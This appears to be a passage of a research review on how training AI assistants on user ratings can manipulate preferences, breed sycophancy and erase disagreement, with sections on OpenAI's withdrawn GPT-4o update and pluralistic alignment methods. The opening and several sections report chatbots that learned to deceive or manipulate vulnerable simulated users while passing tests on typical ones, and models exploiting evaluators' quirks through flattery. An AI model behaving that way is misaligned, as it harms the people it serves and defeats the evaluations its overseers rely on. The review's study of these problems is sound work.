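Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots in 2024, training language models to win approval from users played by other language models. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive these users when doing so earned better feedback. When only a small minority of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everybody else, so a test on typical users could miss the problem. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but made things worse in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

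The second result concerns approval rather than preferences. A chatbot that falsely tells someone it has booked their flight may get a good rating without changing what they want. The result is still relevant because a system that learns to get good ratings by any available means would presumably also learn to change people's preferences if that raised its ratings.

Both sets of simulations show that training can lead a system to influence people when doing so is possible and rewarded. They can't show how often it is possible, since the researchers chose how the simulated people would respond, and a language model playing a user may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The human trials provide evidence that an assistant's behaviour influences real people, but none of them trained its assistant on the participants' own feedback, so they don't test whether such training leads to influence.

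Two findings from the trials suggest that training on users' ratings could reinforce the behaviour that shifts their preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated conversations with the agreeable assistant as more helpful and felt better after them. Training on those ratings would favour the same behaviour that drew people towards the assistant for advice. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on users' approval could explain the trend, but so could developers deliberately making their products friendlier.

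### The study that would settle it

A decisive study would measure people's preferences several times before anyone received an assistant. It would repeat some questions within a session and others on different days, to measure how much each person's answers vary without an assistant. It would then randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without, and ask both groups identically worded questions. Finally, it would question everyone again some months after the first group stopped using the assistant.

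Suppose that at the start of a trial, 30% of each group would take a personal problem to an AI. After two months, the figure is 42% in the group with the assistant and 35% in the group without it. Three months after use stops, the figures are 38% and 35%. Comparing users only before and after the two months would attribute a 12-point change to the assistant. But the group without it also rose 5 points, so the preference influence is 7 points, of which only 3 remain at the follow-up.

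The study would need about 435 people in each group to finish to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Since 84% of their participants with an assistant completed every session, a study with similar retention would need to enrol about 520 people per group. If retention were as low as in the ChatGPT trial, it would need about 1,120 per group, and dropouts could still distort the result.

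Finding a comparison group without an assistant is harder. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a five-week study with weekly surveys, people in the comparison group used the internet and AI agents as they normally would. This design is practical, but it measures only the effect of additional or different use. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Researchers could instead recruit people who rarely use chatbots and randomly assign half of them an assistant, though the results might not hold for people who already rely on one.

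The questions should also go beyond attitudes to AI, to subjects such as work, diet and free time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they would choose may differ from what they do, so researchers could offer real choices alongside the surveys, such as a free session with either a human counsellor or a chatbot. A third group could receive the assistant's factual information on paper, without the conversations. If that group's preferences moved as far as those of the people who talked with the assistant, the facts alone would be enough to explain the change.

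## Evidence on whether people endorse what their choices teach a system

An AI system can change people's preferences in ways they welcome, so a change in preferences doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Researchers also need to compare what a system gives people based on their choices with what they say they want after thinking about it. These answers can be careless, vain or badly informed, so they are evidence of people's desired preferences but not proof.

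### What Twitter users said they wanted

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed can hold people's attention while leaving them worse off. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a similar gap on Twitter (now X). Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by predicting what each user would do with them, such as reply or linger for two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed of recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred it.

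In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and hid them while it worked. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's chronological feed at the same time. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one (yes, no or indifferent). Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

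| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 62% | 52% |

Overall, people wanted the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed. The gain is small, given that Twitter was using detailed predictions about each user and the chronological feed mostly used the time of posting. For political tweets, people preferred the chronological feed's selection. The political tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger and more hostility between the political sides, and left people with a lower opinion of the side they opposed. Learned and stated preferences therefore agreed for most tweets but differed for political ones. About 30% of the feeds contained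 no political tweets.

Neither feed is a perfect basis for comparison. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and Reuters and the *New York Times* each appeared more than 500 times in the chronological feeds. The ranked feed may have reflected more than users' behaviour. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied. If the allegation was true, some of the unwanted tweets came from a company decision rather than from users' behaviour. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

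Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked one, and more happiness. It also contained less political hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. It was also less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing side.

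A feed that gave people what they asked for could therefore leave them knowing less about their opponents' views. Readers may want this even after thinking about it, but it could still be bad for their society and for those readers who would have changed their minds after hearing the other side.

This drawback is partly avoidable. In another simulation, Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that a person had rated equally by favouring those without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side or overriding anyone's answers. The small pool of tweets may also have exaggerated the drawback. About half came from a feed that selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the opposing side to choose from.

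### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, can arise when a model exploits its evaluators' quirks to make its answers look better without improving them. A sycophantic model can flatter users even while contradicting what they say. For example, if someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," the model might reply that they did what was right for them.

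In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

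An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.8 to 6.4. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, even this narrow lead would make the trained model give the flattering answer about 98% of the time.

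Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

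OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong with it. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts, which OpenAI considered a possible risk to mental health. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

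Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and neither includes figures for how many test users liked the update or how many people later objected. OpenAI also calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that short-term approval can favour behaviour that a developer considers unacceptable. It is weaker evidence that users would have rejected the behaviour on reflection, because OpenAI judged the model partly by its own published standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could cite the episode as support for judging an assistant by the standards of its role, since the testers who judged the model in roughly this way noticed a problem that did not show up in the approval figures.

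### Flattery in controlled experiments

Other models besides GPT-4o were also sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

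For general requests for advice, the comparison with people counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. The typical model gave 885 such answers to about 3,000 requests, so the comparison leaves out most of its advice. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. They ran these tests in 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

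Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict in their lives, such as one about excluding somebody, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint with the same title, they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

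On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right and half a point lower for willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Training on these ratings would favour the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

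Similar effects appeared in two experiments in which about 1,600 people read a single reply to an imagined conflict. In one, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower, but flattery influenced their view of the conflict as much as it did when they thought a person had written the reply. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

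The experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so they can't show how flattery compares with balanced advice. The flattering chatbot could have caused the one-point gap by making people more sure of themselves, the disapproving one by making them less sure, or both. People may also have disliked the disapproving chatbot for condemning them without good reason. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral assistant in their three-week trial, and participants still rated the agreeable one as more helpful.

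It is also unclear how many participants would have regretted being flattered. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants rated the chatbot before learning, at the end of the study, that the researchers had told it which side to take. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like a flattering chatbot less once they notice the flattery, much as they stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The researchers could easily have started to test this by repeating the question about future use after the explanation.

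### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Another sign that someone's choices differ from their desired preferences is that they keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together but can diverge, as in severe addiction.

Kirk and colleagues tested for such a separation in their trial of warmer and colder assistants. The warmer versions lost much of their early appeal but still increased people's interest in AI companionship. Participants also rated each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions. It rose over the month for everybody, and faster with the warmer versions, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

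Fading excitement and growing attachment are normal in a good friendship too. But Kirk and colleagues argue that friends usually come to feel better understood, while participants in their study felt less connected and less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions.

Warmth also brought no detectable improvement in health. After a month, people with warmer and colder assistants had almost identical emotional health and no detectable difference in social health, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

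Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen:

- For 45.2%, both rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
- For 13.8%, liking rose and sadness fell.
- For 23.0%, liking fell and sadness rose. The researchers treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence.

The 23% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both changes. The actual share was lower, which means liking and wanting went together more often than chance would predict.

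The randomised comparison is better evidence of a problem. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer assistant instead of a colder one, one more person shows the pattern of falling liking and rising sadness. The estimate is one more in every 11 when the warmer assistant also discusses emotional topics and the colder one discusses politics. The risk is modest, but a popular assistant that behaved this way could affect many people.

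The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people in another study who had talked to an assistant only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, people did not say goodbye more often to the warmer versions than to the colder ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps just to be polite.

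Someone may feel sad at parting from an assistant without minding the attachment, so sadness alone doesn't show a craving that the person would rather not have. To identify users who are unwilling in Frankfurt's sense, researchers would have to ask people whether they wanted to be as attached as they were.

### Can people's answers be trusted?

The Twitter audit used people's answers to check what their behaviour had taught the system, but answers can also mislead. In the experiments on flattery, people said that the flattering chatbot gave better advice. ChatGPT's users likewise gave flattering replies a thumbs-up. A rating is more deliberate than a pause on a video, but it can still express a passing pleasure. A *stated preference*, meaning what a person says they want, can therefore differ from a desired preference.

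The wording of a question can change what a developer learns. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warmer assistants more engaging and likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful, and their ratings of helpfulness stayed fairly steady over the month. A developer who trained on ratings of engagement would make the assistant warmer, but one who trained on ratings of helpfulness would have no reason to. People may also find flattery helpful, however, so asking about helpfulness does not solve the problem of flattery.

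People may also describe themselves as they would like to be seen. A man who enjoys political arguments might say in a survey that he wants calm discussion because that sounds more mature. The Twitter audit gives some reason to doubt that this explains its results. If participants had been trying to look fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents, but the feed built from their answers contained about as many of those attacks as before. Committed partisans may be proud of their hostility, however, so this doesn't rule out that they answered to look good.

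Even an honest answer can be hard to use, because "tweets like this one" could mean tweets by the same author, on the same subject or in the same tone. Someone might also enjoy each of ten jokes without wanting a feed full of them. Participants judged about twenty tweets in half an hour, and although the survey included attention checks, Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue.

Asking people what they want may also create the preference they sincerely report. Brown imagines a lawyer who comes to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. She might not have reported that wish in a survey the day before.

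This evidence counts against ignoring behaviour, though it doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide in general. People wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as useful because it usually means something went wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, liking and wanting moved in the same direction for 63% of people. Platforms also have far more data on behaviour than on what people say they want. It makes sense to use behaviour where it usually matches people's considered answers, and to ask people directly about subjects where it often doesn't, such as politics and personal conflicts.

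### Letting people set the objective and checking whether they keep it

None of these studies let people design a system for themselves and then use it for an extended period. Milli and colleagues' participants never used the feed built from their answers, and the chatbot trials assigned each person an assistant. In a stronger test, researchers would explain to people how a system works, let them choose what it should aim for, and ask them months later whether they still wanted it.

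OpenAI was well placed to run such a test, because it promised users a choice of default personalities after withdrawing the update. It could tell volunteers that people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and show them flattering and frank answers to the same question. Each volunteer would then write a short instruction, such as "Tell me when you think I'm wrong." Half would use an assistant that followed their instruction for two months and then the standard one for two months, and the other half would use the two in the opposite order. At the end, each volunteer would choose which assistant to keep.

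The final choice should take the same effort either way, because people often leave their settings alone. If 80% of volunteers still had their own instruction switched on after two months, but 75% of a comparison group had also kept one that the researchers picked for them, inertia rather than endorsement could explain most of the result.

If people dropped their own instruction, researchers would need to know why. One volunteer might switch it off during an argument with her sister because she wanted somebody to take her side, though she might still endorse it. Another might find after two months that the assistant objected to everything, including her good ideas, and so learn something about what she wants. Asking volunteers to make decisions that take effect a week later would reduce the influence of a passing mood, and asking for their reasons would help to separate the two cases.

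The system could still have shaped a person's final choice, as it did for Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she was content to eat badly. Volunteers could therefore write down at the start what they hoped to gain, such as fewer quarrels or better decisions about money. If someone later preferred the flattering assistant but had quarrelled more, researchers could show her what she had written and ask whether her aims had changed. This would not settle whether her earlier or later aims should count, but she would choose knowing what had happened.

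Volunteers would probably think more about their settings than most people do. Many users ignore the controls they already have, so a developer would still have to choose a default for them. The instructions that informed volunteers kept would be a better basis for that default than the answers people liked at first sight.

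## Where in training disagreement is lost, and what each remedy restores

A developer can lose a disagreement before anyone has rated anything, because raters can only choose among the answers a model has written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes a religious reply, raters will seldom be able to choose one, and the data will contain little sign that anybody wanted it.

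Disagreement can also disappear later. A label may record too little about why someone chose an answer, a reward model may merge different people's views, and optimisation may make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. A remedy for one of these losses may not fix the others.

### Candidate answers that are too alike

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Most of the prompts used two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the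 other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices covered every combination of these values, although the typical person was near the middle. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

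Part of the spread among people is probably noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales, so if those prompts were split evenly between them, each person's position on a scale came from about seven choices. Someone choosing at random would often land well away from the middle. But that noise can't explain why 21 models all leaned the same way.

Developers usually sample each candidate answer independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes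 a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more diverse candidate answers change what a model can learn. They made three training sets using prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset built to capture varied preferences. For the first set, they sampled candidates independently from one model, and for the second, independently from 21 models. For the third, one model wrote a diverse group of candidates together. A judge model labelled all three sets, always picking the answer closer to a chosen value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on either independently sampled set beat their original versions on the chosen value about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the diverse candidates won about 70–90% of the time.

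This is good evidence that narrow candidates can block learning, because the prompts and the labelling method stayed the same. Responses from one model asked for variety were more useful than responses sampled in the usual way from 21 models. But the same judge labelled the training data and graded the trained models, and it applied one value consistently, so there was no disagreement among raters to preserve. The experiment shows that a developer can teach a model a neglected value, but it does not show whether a model trained on everyone's choices would keep several values at once.

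Zhang and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset to help researchers study that question. In it, 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM had one annotator per prompt, so researchers can't see directly how people split over the same answers.

### Similar answers from different models

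Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to doubt that a developer can get variety by combining models from several companies. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A similarity score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction.

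When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

However, any two sensible answers to the same request will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues' comparison was too easy because it used answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8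 two to three times as often, so some narrowing remains after the fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues' paper has more than one version, and a more cautious version than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

Neither team has a set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of the answers about time in Jiang and colleagues' data compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity and might make it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with human writers because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

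### Varied wording and varied values

A lack of variety in metaphors is also different from a lack of variety in values. A religious person and an atheist could both compare time to a river, and a model could write a hundred different metaphors without expressing any view that people dispute.

Even within metaphors, variety of wording and variety of ideas can change by different amounts. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, a measure of the embeddings' spread across different directions rose by 66% within the typical model. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify more of the answers, so the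 count of ideas is less certain.

When a developer claims to represent people's views, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask for evidence that the model covers the range of those views. In their example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets, fifty differently worded arguments in favour would be varied but would leave out everybody who is opposed. To test coverage, researchers must first find out which positions people hold, then check whether the model presents them.

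Matching the overall split of opinion isn't enough either. Suppose 80% of younger residents and 20% of older ones support the expansion, and the two groups are equally large. A model that swaps the two figures gets the total right, at 50%, but both groups badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani use these numbers to show that a developer has to state whose views a model should match before anyone can test whether it does.

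### What a label leaves out

Recruiting a wider range of raters is the obvious remedy for a narrow dataset. PRISM includes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

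Even among people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to include unpopular views. Participants openly disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safety rules should be. Many also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request.

A pick between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. One person may pick an answer because it cites a medical journal, and another may pick the same answer because it contradicts official advice. Both picks raise that answer's score. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's percentages are approximate, since the descriptions averaged only 40 words and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Still, a developer who had the descriptions could think of follow-up questions that would not occur to someone who had only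 the picks. The Community Alignment dataset provides some of this information, with written explanations for 44% of its comparisons.

Forced choices also discard good answers when a prompt has more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent, which could reasonably be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and explained why. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

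The 79% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If each judge had accepted each answer independently with a 65% chance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people found many answers acceptable, not that they disagreed. Three judges who all accept both 1957 and 1963, for example, agree with one another. The participants' explanations are better evidence of real differences, because they show that some of the discarded answers made sense within a particular local or cultural outlook.

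The loss also depends on how the developer uses the labels. Chua and colleagues criticise choosing one winner, but a reward model can give two good answers nearly equal scores. The loss then occurs when the developer trains the model to favour the answer with the slightly higher score. Asking about each answer separately would still help, because the developer would learn that both were acceptable.

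### Several reward functions instead of one

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments of each item and compared reward models' scores with people's average ratings. The scores matched the averages less closely where people disagreed, and also where answers were about equally good. Some of this decline would happen with any scorer, because small errors can reorder answers whose average ratings hardly differ, and an average is less precise when people disagree. The finding is a reason to collect many judgments of the same answer, but it doesn't measure how much disagreement a reward model loses.

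*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward function with a small collection of them, called an ensemble. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the share of its functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. In the dinner recipe example, 60% of people picked the meat recipe and 40% the vegetarian one. Five equally weighted functions would be calibrated for this pair if three scored the meat recipe higher and two scored the vegetarian one higher.

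The developer then trains a separate model on each function. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is small, each model will nearly always give the recipe its own function scores highest. Three models will give meat recipes and two will give vegetarian ones, so the collection keeps the 60:40 split. The chatbot can show the user several models' answers, let the user choose a model, or pick one at random for each request.

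A fairly small ensemble can be accurate. If a developer could copy the full preferences of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error for any pair of answers would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer one of them. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would keep it to 0.01, a typical error of about ten percentage points. But nobody has people's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. They instead build an approximate one step by step, fitting each new function to the error that remains.

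In their experiments, the ensembles had less error than the best possible single function. A single function is easy to beat on their measure, which treats it as predicting that everybody prefers the option it scores higher. When people split 60:40 over a pair, its squared error is therefore at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model already predicts the 60:40 split if we read the score gap as a probability. The ensemble's advantage over such a model is that the split can persist through the next stage of training.

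Calibration also leaves out information about individuals. Suppose half the people in one city rank steak first, pizza second and lentils third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second city, half rank pizza first, steak second and lentils third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of dishes splits 50:50 in both cities, so the same ensemble is calibrated for both. But a cook looking for a compromise should serve pizza in the first city and steak in the second, because those are everyone's second choices. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise shares cannot reveal the true mix of people. Their ensemble also counts only which answer each function prefers, so it does not restore the intensity of anyone's preference.

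They also prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. This guards against a model built around an extreme view. But because the test measures only how unusual a set of preferences is, a harmless minority could fail it too.

### A reward function for each person

A developer who records who made each pick can keep people separate. The usual method describes every answer by a short list of features, learned from everyone's picks, and gives each person their own weights. Person i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

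rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ is the shared list of features and λᵢ is the person's list of weights. If the features of a recipe are richness and spiciness, someone with weights 2 and −1 likes rich food and dislikes spice. A new user needs only a few picks to reveal two weights, because the system has already learned the features from other people.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks how varied users must be for personalized alignment to work. Suppose every user values richness and spiciness equally, though some care about both more than others do. Their choices reveal only the total of the two, so the system never learns to distinguish a creamy korma from a fiery broth with the same total. Adding a million more users with the usual taste would not prepare it for a new user who wanted only the korma.

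Kang's condition is that users' weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. If they do, a simple learning method's total loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The theorems cover a fixed set of users and assume that each user's best answer beats the next by some minimum margin, which excludes people who are almost indifferent.

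This gives developers a reason to seek out people with unusual preferences as well as larger samples. The candidates must vary too. If every recipe is equally spicy, users can't reveal how they feel about spice, however varied their tastes are. Kang acknowledges that these methods have a mixed record. Some studies report that they beat a shared reward model, while others find that the shared model often does as well or better. Even where they work, they raise the separate question of how an assistant fitted to one person affects that person over the years.

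A developer that must release a single model can keep groups' rewards separate and combine them only at the end. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared using the average, lowest or highest reward with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They treated countries in Pew surveys as the groups and report that the adaptive rule was the fairest and remained competitive on how well the model matched the groups. But their fairness index measures only how equal the groups' scores are. Two groups with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 get an index of 0.96, while two groups that both score 0.3 get a perfect 1, so readers also need the average or the lowest score.

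### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

The final loss comes from optimisation. The KL penalty can be written as the difference between two quantities:

β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π, π₀) − β · H(π)

H(π) is the *entropy* of the trained model, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. H(π, π₀) is the *cross-entropy*, which is higher when the trained model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Ordinary RLHF uses the same weight β for both, so a developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting point also reduces the reward for variety.

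Slocum and colleagues separate the two weights in a method they call soft preference learning. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

so that α controls variety and β controls closeness to the starting model. When α = β, this is ordinary RLHF. For two answers, where a share p of people pick answer A, the result is

odds of A = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

The table applies this formula to the meat recipe, which 60% of people pick, first with a starting model that gives the two recipes equally often and then with one that gives the meat recipe 99 times in 100.

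| Weights | Meat recipe, even start | Meat recipe, start at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98% | 99.98% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 88% | 98.7% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 70% |

With α = 1, a model that starts evenly split reproduces the population's split exactly, and one that starts lopsided comes much closer to it. But Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall when they increased variety too much. Their published illustration sets α to twice β, as in the middle row. If their β was 0.1, that setting would still turn a 60% majority into 88% or more.

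In that illustration, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on existing human comparisons, then had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After ordinary DPO, the model kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. The new method gave more variety in all three. Raising the ordinary model's temperature to 1.4 also gave more variety, but filled some stories with fragments that weren't words. They also report more varied meaning and vocabulary with the new method, and better accuracy on hard maths problems when the model gets several attempts.

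The characters' names and relatives are surface details, not values, and the plots may have changed less than these details did. The paper's two sample stories for the new method are both about a doctor with a gravely ill relative, as is at least one of its two for DPO. Two stories are too few to prove anything, but they show why researchers need to count ideas and viewpoints as well as surface details.

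The method also can't change how ordinary training would rank complete answers by probability, because its best model is mathematically a flattened copy of the one that training would produce. If the reward model scores a secular and a religious reply to the grieving user sensibly, the method can bring them closer in probability. But it can't correct the scores of religious replies that hardly ever appeared in the data, or measure how much either group of users cares.

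### Raters who prefer the familiar

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, attributes part of it to *typicality bias* in the raters' picks, a tendency to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes this finding as a preference for answers that the base model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that fits the raters' picks perfectly will reproduce the bias, and more picks won't remove it.

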